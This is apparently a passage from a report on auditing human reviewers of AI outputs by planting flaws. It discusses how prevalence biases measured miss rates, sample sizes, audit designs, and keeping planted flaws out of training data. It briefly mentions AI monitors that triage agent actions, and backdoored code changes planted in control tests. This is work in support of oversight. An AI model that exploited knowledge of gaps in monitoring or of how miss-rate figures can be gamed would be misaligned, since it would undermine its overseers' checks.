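People differ greatly in how far they move their criterion. Layher, Dixit and Miller (2020), in *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?*, report that some people shift almost as far as they should while others don't shift at all, even when they know shifting would help. These differences were stable in repeated tests, including one series of ten sessions over six weeks, and personality and motivation didn't explain them. In the airport study, 10 of the 31 screeners hardly changed how often they stopped a bag when they received the stricter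 rule.

An average value of w can work reasonably well for a whole team. Suppose half of the reviewers make the full ideal shift and the other half make none. In the example, the first group misses 67% of flaws and the second misses 20%, so the team misses 44% if both groups see equally many flaws. Using a w of one half for everyone gives 42%, which is close for the team but badly wrong for every individual reviewer. To assess individuals, the team would have to measure each person at two or more prevalences, which takes many more planted flaws. Layher and colleagues' results suggest that a person's tendency to shift would stay fairly constant between audits.

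Planted flaws that are easier to spot than real ones cause a larger problem. Suppose d' is 2.49 for planted flaws but only 2 for real ones. At a false alarm rate of 5%, reviewers miss 20% of the planted flaws and 36% of the real ones. If the false alarm rate drops to 1.1% in ordinary work, the criterion formula predicts a miss rate of 42% from the planted-flaw results, but reviewers miss 61% of the real flaws. Measuring at several prevalences doesn't help, because every measured miss rate would be too low. The measured 20% would still be a valid minimum, but far below the real 61%.

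A team can make planted errors more realistic by reusing real ones, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Errors that reviewers caught are probably easier to find than average, and errors that they missed and someone discovered later are probably harder. A set with both kinds may be more representative, but the team still has to decide how many of each to include.

### Corrections in medicine and quality control

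Medical researchers often correct for imperfect tests, but usually to estimate how common a disease is. *Global seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 antibodies*, a review of studies of how many people had antibodies to the virus, included 587 estimates that had this kind of correction. The standard formula, written here for reviewers, is:

true prevalence = (share of items flagged − F) / (H − F)

The formula can fail if H and F come from a setting with a different prevalence. At 1% prevalence, reviewers with a miss rate of 42% and a false alarm rate of 1.1% flag about 1.7% of all answers. With those rates, the formula gives a prevalence of 1%. With the rates from the seeded batch, it gives (0.017 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about −4%, which is impossible. A negative result is a warning that the reviewers' error rates have changed.

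Other corrections adjust for mistakes in the answer key. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares several of them in simulations where the hit and false alarm rates are fixed, so it doesn't address changes in reviewers' behaviour. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* also corrects for unreliable interpretation of the results. In its example, errors in the key distort the measured hit rate more when the disease is rare.

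Planting avoids most of that distortion of the hit rate, because the team knows where the planted flaws are. But the team can still overestimate the false alarm rate, because some unplanted answers contain real flaws. In the seeded batch, the reviewers correctly flagged eight real flaws that the team hadn't planted and wrongly flagged 40 of the 800 clean answers. If the team counted all 48 flags as mistakes, it would measure a false alarm rate of 5.9% instead of 5%.

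Medical researchers recognise that a test's error rates can vary with prevalence. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant association between the two. In the pooled results, the share of healthy people that a test cleared fell by 0.1 to 0.5% for each percentage point that prevalence rose. However, places with more disease also tend to have different kinds of patients, so these results don't isolate the effect of rarity on the people reading the tests. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, which discusses tuberculosis tests, recommends evaluating hit and false alarm rates at different prevalences and cutoffs, but doesn't give a conversion for human reviewers.

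The closest published model comes from factory inspection. *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* (1995) uses signal detection theory to model how inspectors' misses and false alarms vary with the share of defective items. Its abstract describes a numerical example but no test on real inspectors.

No study seems to have validated any of these corrections on people who review text. A team could run a small test by using its results at 20% prevalence to predict the miss rate at 5%, then measuring that rate. If the prediction failed, the team would have good reason not to trust the correction at 1%. Even an accurate prediction would leave the correction untested at 1%, where reviewers might stop reading much earlier.

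## Choosing how many flaws to plant in AI outputs

The best seeding rate depends mostly on how many outputs already have flaws. Planting flaws in 20% of outputs changes a reviewer's work only a little if almost a third are already flawed, but it makes flaws about 20 times as common if the natural rate is 1%. When an AI makes frequent mistakes, a team may not need to plant any, because rechecking a few hundred ordinary outputs can reveal enough real misses to measure the miss rate.

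### Natural flaw rates

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Many failures involved medicines, allergies or invented patient identities, and some notes on telephone consultations described a physical examination. By contrast, the small model that drafted financial briefs for Lijo made no errors in 140 briefs. If no flaws are found in k outputs, we can be 95% confident that the flaw rate is below about 3/k, which is 2.1% for 140 briefs.

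Other AI outputs fall in between. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites tests of commercial legal research tools, each covering particular tools at one point in time. *Between the Commits* (2026) looked for mistakes that an AI made and corrected while writing a whole codebase. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), trainee doctors looked for unsupported content in reports that an AI had reorganised.

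| Output | Flaw counted | Share with a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes from AI scribes | Any verified failure | 31.3% |
| Answers from legal research tools | Incorrect or unsupported answer | 17–33% |
| Pieces of AI-written code, before commit | Error in the code or its tests | 14.3% |
| Reorganised CT reports | Unsupported content | 1.5% |
| Reorganised X-ray reports | Unsupported content | 1.0% |
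| Financial briefs | Wrong figure | Below 2.1% |

The radiology figures would be higher if they covered every kind of error. Among the 100 reports that scored worst on an automatic measure, the main problem was missing content in 63 and unsupported content in 4.

How strict the checkers are matters at least as much. Fox and colleagues counted a failure only if it survived attempts by AI models to refute it. When they rechecked a fifth of the notes with a more lenient instruction, the share of suspected errors that the same model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of those notes had a failure. Fox and colleagues also cite a vendor's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without it found them in 6.2%. A team should therefore estimate its natural flaw rate using the same definition of a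 flaw as its reviewers.

When each item is a long document, nearly every item may already have a flaw. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 published papers. Planting an error in a paper that already has one doesn't raise the number of flawed papers, so an audit of long documents should count each claim or section as an item instead.

Filters also change the prevalence of flaws that reviewers see. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) discusses AI monitors that pass suspicious actions by AI agents to human reviewers. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are flawed, and a monitor flags 80 of these along with 1% of the rest. The reviewers receive 1,079 actions, so the natural prevalence for them is 7.4%, compared with 0.1% across all actions.

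### How far planting lowers the measured miss rate

Suppose a team plants flaws in a random share s of its outputs, without knowing which ones are already flawed. If the natural prevalence is q, the prevalence during the audit is:

q + s(1 − q)

In the experiments used earlier to extend the trend, the miss rate rose by roughly 13 to 26 percentage points for each tenfold drop in prevalence. If people who review AI outputs respond in the same way, planting flaws in 20% of outputs would make the measured miss rate too low by these amounts:

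| Natural prevalence | Prevalence during the audit | Increase | Measured miss rate too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.3% (scribe notes) | 45% | 1.4 times | 2–4 points |
| 14.3% (code before commit) | 31% | 2.2 times | 4–9 points |
| 2.1% (upper limit for the briefs) | 22% | 10 times | 13–26 points |
| 1.0% (X-ray reports) | 21% | 21 times | 17–34 points |
| 0.1% | 20% | 200 times | 30–60 points |

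The same audit is nearly harmless for the scribe notes but badly misleading for the briefs, even if the briefs have as many errors as is consistent with Lijo's result. The last row is the least certain because few of the experiments tested prevalence below 1%.

### Seeding rates in published audits

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to check an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers planted errors by changing 34 of the 120 ratings. They dropped eight of these from the analysis as invalid and compared the other 26 with 80 correct ratings, so about 25% of the ratings they analysed had a planted error. Only six of the 86 unchanged ratings were clearly wrong, so planting raised the prevalence of errors from 7% to at least 27%. The participants missed 56% of the planted errors.

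In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists listed the errors in reports with zero to seven planted errors, and more than 90% of their readings must have been of reports with at least one. They logged 1,582 errors in total and averaged only 4.2 per reading on the reports with the most planted errors, so they must have done at least 370 readings. Only 32 of those were of reports with no planted errors.

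| Audit | Share of items with a planted flaw |
|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues' mammograms in the clinic | About 0.7% |
| Projected threats in cabin baggage | 2% |
| Projected threats in hold baggage | 3% |
| AI ratings of teaching videos | 28% |
| Radiology reports in *RadMatch* | More than 90% |

The three low rates come from live work and the two high ones from separate tests. Researchers running a test have good reason to plant many flaws, because a few paid experts have to review enough flawed outputs between them.

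### How many flaws are enough

If each planted flaw is an independent trial, the number needed is:

n = m(1 − m) / SE²

The number of flaws to plant is n = m(1 − m) / SE², where m is the expected miss rate and SE is the standard error the team will accept. For a miss rate of 30% and a standard error of 5 percentage points, n is 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.05², or 84. The 95% interval is then about 20% to 40%. Halving the standard error to 2.5 points takes four times as many flaws, or 336.

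A lower seeding rate spreads these 84 flaws over more outputs. If the natural prevalence is 1%, the choice looks like this:

| Seeding rate | Outputs needed | Prevalence during the audit | Measured miss rate too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 420 | 21% | 17–34 points |
| 5% | 1,680 | 6% | 10–20 points |
| 2% | 4,200 | 3% | 6–12 points |
| 1% | 8,400 | 2% | 4–8 points |
| 0.25% | 33,600 | 1.2% | 1–2 points |

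A team that can review only a fixed number of outputs has to balance bias against chance error. With 2,000 outputs, a 20% seeding rate provides 400 planted flaws and a standard error of only 2.3 points, but bias still puts the result off by 17 to 34 points. A 1% rate provides 20 flaws and a standard error of 10 points. Combining bias and chance error (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives a typical error of 17–34 points at a 20% rate, 11–21 at 5%, 10–14 at 2%, 11–13 at 1% and about 15 at 0.5%. The best rate for this team is therefore about 1–2%, close to the natural prevalence. A later correction for bias, which this calculation leaves out, could make a higher rate worthwhile if the team trusted it.

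Planting 84 flaws is too few if some reviewers are much better than others. If each reviewer sees k planted flaws, and r is the correlation between one reviewer's results on different flaws, the team needs 1 + (k − 1)r times as many flaws. With seven flaws per reviewer and an r of 0.1, that is 1.6 times as many, or about 134.

The same problem arises when many people judge the same few flaws. The experts in the teaching-video study made 312 judgements of only 26 planted errors. If the correlation between judgements of the same error were 0.2, those 312 would provide about as much information as 98 independent judgements.

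Treating tasks done by the same worker as independent makes a result look too certain. In a simulation by Lijo with 16 workers doing 15 tasks each, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true value only 88% of the time. Recalculating the result with each worker left out in turn gave intervals that contained it 95% of the time.

### Four ways to run the audit

A team can plant flaws in live work at one low rate, plant them at several rates, run a separate test, or recheck ordinary work without planting any. The table is based on an assumed natural prevalence of 1% and at least 84 flaws at each rate.

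| | Low rate | Several rates | Separate test | Recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 8,400 at 1% | 6,300 at 2%, 5% and 20% | 168 at 50% | 8,400 |
| Extra work | Make 84 flaws | Make 252 flaws | Make 84 flaws and review 168 extra outputs | Check 8,400 outputs again |
| What reviewers can know beforehand | That audits happen, but not when | That audits happen, but not their own rate | Everything except where the flaws are | Everything except which outputs will be rechecked |
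| When to give feedback | After the audit | After every group has finished | After the session | After the recheck |
| Real flaw types | Only if the planted ones match | Only if the planted ones match | Only if the planted ones match | Yes |
| Could a planted flaw get out? | Yes | Yes | Only if test files get mixed up with real ones | No |

At a low planting rate of about 1%, forty reviewers could each check 210 outputs and see about two planted flaws. That is enough to measure the team's miss rate but too few to judge any one reviewer. Reviewers would have checked most of these outputs anyway, so the main drawback is delay. A team that reviews 200 outputs a day would need 42 days for this audit, compared with about two days for an audit that plants the same number of flaws at a 20% rate.

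To compare several seeding rates, the team assigns reviewers to them at random and then fits a curve to the reviewers' miss rates. It should also randomly assign the planted flaws to groups, so that no group gets easier ones. Each reviewer should stay at one rate, because habits from a high-prevalence period can persist into the next one.

This design needs more flaws than the table suggests to detect a prevalence effect reliably. Miss rates at seeding rates of 2% and 20% could be expected to differ by as little as 11 percentage points. Detecting a difference of that size four times out of five takes about 240 planted flaws in each group, which means about 12,000 outputs for the 2% group alone. The groups also have to avoid discussing what they find with each other until the review is finished.

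A **separate test** of 168 outputs takes 14 hours of reviewing in total, at five minutes per output. It can compare reviewers or show which kinds of flaw they overlook, without deceiving staff during their real work. But its miss rate is a poor guide to the miss rate in ordinary work, as the mammogram study showed.

**Rechecking** outputs is the only design that leaves prevalence unchanged and uses real flaws. It takes less time when flaws are common. If 31.3% of outputs are flawed, a sample of 269 contains about 84 flaws, and rechecking each output for ten minutes takes 45 hours. If 1% are flawed, a sample with as many flaws takes 1,400 hours to recheck.

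A recheck underestimates the miss rate because the second reviewer misses flaws too. Suppose 100 outputs are flawed and the first reviewer misses 30 of them, a true miss rate of 30%. If the second reviewer finds 24 of those 30, the measured miss rate is 24 / 94, or 26%. If both reviewers tend to overlook the same things and the second finds only 15, the measured rate drops to 15 / 85, or 18%. The second reviewer therefore needs more time or better evidence than the first, and shouldn't know which outputs the first one flagged.

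In *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), a radiologist checked 100 AI reports against the X-rays and found significant errors in eight. Two weeks later, the radiologist checked them again, this time with a record of how the AI had reached its findings, and found errors in the same eight reports and three more. The median time per report rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds.

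If those 11 reports were the only flawed ones, the first check missed three of them, or 27% (95% interval about 10% to 57%). But one radiologist did both checks and may have overlooked other errors each time, and no one else confirmed the three errors found later.

A team can save time by rechecking suspicious outputs more often than others. All 11 radiology reports with unsupported content had automatic scores in the bottom 30%, so rechecking only the reports in that range would have found all 11 with less than a third of the work. With just 11 cases, though, up to about 24% of such flaws could be in higher-scoring reports, so the team should also recheck a random sample of those and weight the results to account for the different recheck rates.

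Asking reviewers to rate the outputs they have just checked can't replace planting errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians evaluated 356 of 7,545 AI notes for errors. Such an evaluation can help estimate how often the AI errs, but it can't show which errors the physicians missed unless someone else checks the same notes.

A sensible first step is to carefully recheck about 300 ordinary outputs. If 90 of them have flaws, the team already has enough flaws to estimate the miss rate without planting any. If none do, the natural prevalence is probably below 1%, and the team will need to plant flaws or recheck a very large number of outputs.

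### Making planted flaws realistic

Many attempts to plant a flaw fail. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes, and 44% of their 126 attempts failed. Usually the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, or the edited note no longer read naturally. At that rate, a team needs about 150 attempts to get 84 usable omissions.

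In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people rated 50 contradictions that an AI had inserted into research papers. They thought only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated, but 34% didn't fit with the surrounding sentences. A reviewer may therefore notice that a passage doesn't fit without understanding the error in it.

Planted flaws can also be too trivial. *RadMatch* injected only errors that were meant to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings they logged to be insignificant. A reviewer who lets such a flaw through may have seen it and decided it didn't matter. To avoid counting these as misses, someone who didn't write the flaws should rate their seriousness before the audit starts.

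The size of the planted errors also affects how many reviewers catch. In the teaching-video study, experts caught 29% of planted errors that moved a rating by two points and 55% of those that moved it by four. An audit with only large errors would have made the same experts look much better.

The overall miss rate depends on the proportions of the planted flaws as well as their kinds. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of false statements and 60% of omissions. Fox and colleagues classed 23% of the scribes' errors as omissions, but the share was 86% in an earlier audit they cite. The overall miss rate would be 29% with the first mix and 54% with the second. A team can plant equal numbers of each kind, calculate separate miss rates, and weight these by the mix it finds in its own recheck. The mix would matter less if people missed both kinds equally often. In a planted-error study that Fox and colleagues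 cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

A team could instead plant difficult details in the AI's input and let it make its own mistakes. The scribe researchers wrote 30 consultations with details that AI scribes tend to mishandle, but only 18% of the resulting notes had a verified failure, compared with 43% of the notes on recorded British consultations. Flaws produced this way would be genuine, but someone would have to find them all before the audit could begin.

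### Keeping planted flaws away from users and training data

If reviewers miss 30% of 84 planted flaws, they approve about 25 outputs that the team has deliberately damaged, whatever the seeding rate. Those 25 make up about 7% of the approved outputs if the team seeds at 20%, and 0.3% if it seeds at 1%. If a company trains its next model on approved outputs, seeding at 20% would therefore contaminate the training data much more.

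The safest method is to plant flaws in copies that cannot reach users. After a copy is reviewed, the audit system holds it, records the decision and then deletes it, while the original goes to another reviewer as ordinary work. This adds 84 reviews to an audit of 8,400 outputs. Swapping the original back in after the first review would be riskier, because the reviewer may have stopped reading at the planted flaw and never reached a real one.

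Code needs stricter separation because a planted security hole would make a product vulnerable if it were released. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* gives a backdoored code change as an example of a flaw to plant in controlled tests. A team could run these tests in a separate copy of the codebase, although reviewers who noticed the difference would know they were being tested.

Some studies give users outputs with planted flaws. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), researchers inserted small bugs into AI code that 917 students used for programming exercises. Natural and injected bugs were about equally common, and the researchers logged the injected ones. A clinical audit should use invented patients, as the mammogram study did, because a wrong dose in a patient's note could do far more harm than a bug in an exercise.

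The log of planted flaws should also include the reviewers' decisions about them. A model trained on those decisions could learn from the 25 misses that the flaws are acceptable, even if the damaged outputs are kept out of the training data.

### Measuring reviewers or keeping them alert

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses people who oversee AI-built software, recommends planting faults to measure periodically how many faults reviewers can catch without help. It also recommends planted faults as regular practice at checking, so that reviewers stay vigilant.

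One audit can't do a good job of both keeping reviewers alert and measuring their usual performance. To keep reviewers alert, a team should plant flaws often, vary their kinds and reveal each miss quickly. These steps are likely to make reviewers catch more flaws than they normally would. To measure usual performance, the team should plant few flaws and withhold feedback until the end.

The exception is a team that plants flaws indefinitely. Its reviewers always work at the seeded prevalence, so the measured miss rate needs no conversion, at least for flaws that resemble the planted ones. That miss rate stops applying if the team ends the programme or plants flaws less often.

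A team that wants to measure miss rates and also run an alertness programme can measure first and start the programme afterwards. It could also leave a random group of reviewers out of the programme and measure the two groups separately. Pausing the programme for a week would be less reliable, because the effects of frequent flaws and feedback may last longer than that.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the AI with how often the AI is wrong. This works when flaws are common, but a team learns little from it when they are rare. If only 1% of outputs are flawed, a conscientious reviewer who catches 70% of flaws has about a 25% chance of finding none in 200 outputs.

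### What an audit should report

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes that frontier AI companies publish the share of planted flaws that both their AI monitors and their human reviewers miss. On its own, this figure would be easy to improve without better reviewing. If the natural prevalence is 1%, a company that seeds at 20% could report a miss rate 13 to 26 points lower than one that seeds at 1%, with equally good reviewers. Readers can interpret the figure only if the audit also reports:

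- **Prevalence:** the natural flaw rate with its interval, the seeding rate, and the total prevalence that reviewers faced. This includes what counted as one item and the exact instructions for deciding what was a flaw.
- **The planted flaws:** how many there were of each kind and seriousness, who made them, and how many the team dropped as invalid.
- **Results:** misses by type of flaw and false alarms on clean outputs, with intervals that allow for differences between reviewers. Where AI monitors filter the work first, their misses should be separate from those of people.
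- **What counted as a catch:** noticing a flaw and correcting it can differ. The experts in the teaching-video study often disagreed with a planted rating but seldom changed their own.
- **Conditions:** what reviewers knew about the audit, what feedback they got and when, and how much time they had.
- **The raw and converted miss rates:** both figures, with the assumptions behind the conversion.
- **Removal:** whether the team accounted for every planted flaw and kept it out of finished work and training data.

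Planted flaws should stay private while they are in use. Litvak published a full set of planted errors and notes that this made the set useless as a test. Auditors can describe the kinds of flaw they used and print examples they have retired.

A short report on the low-rate audit above could state that reviewers missed 25 of 84 planted flaws (30%, 95% interval 21% to 40%) when 2% of outputs were flawed. It would add that the miss rate is probably 4 to 8 percentage points higher in ordinary work, where about 1% of outputs are flawed, if reviewers respond to rarity as people did in the search experiments.
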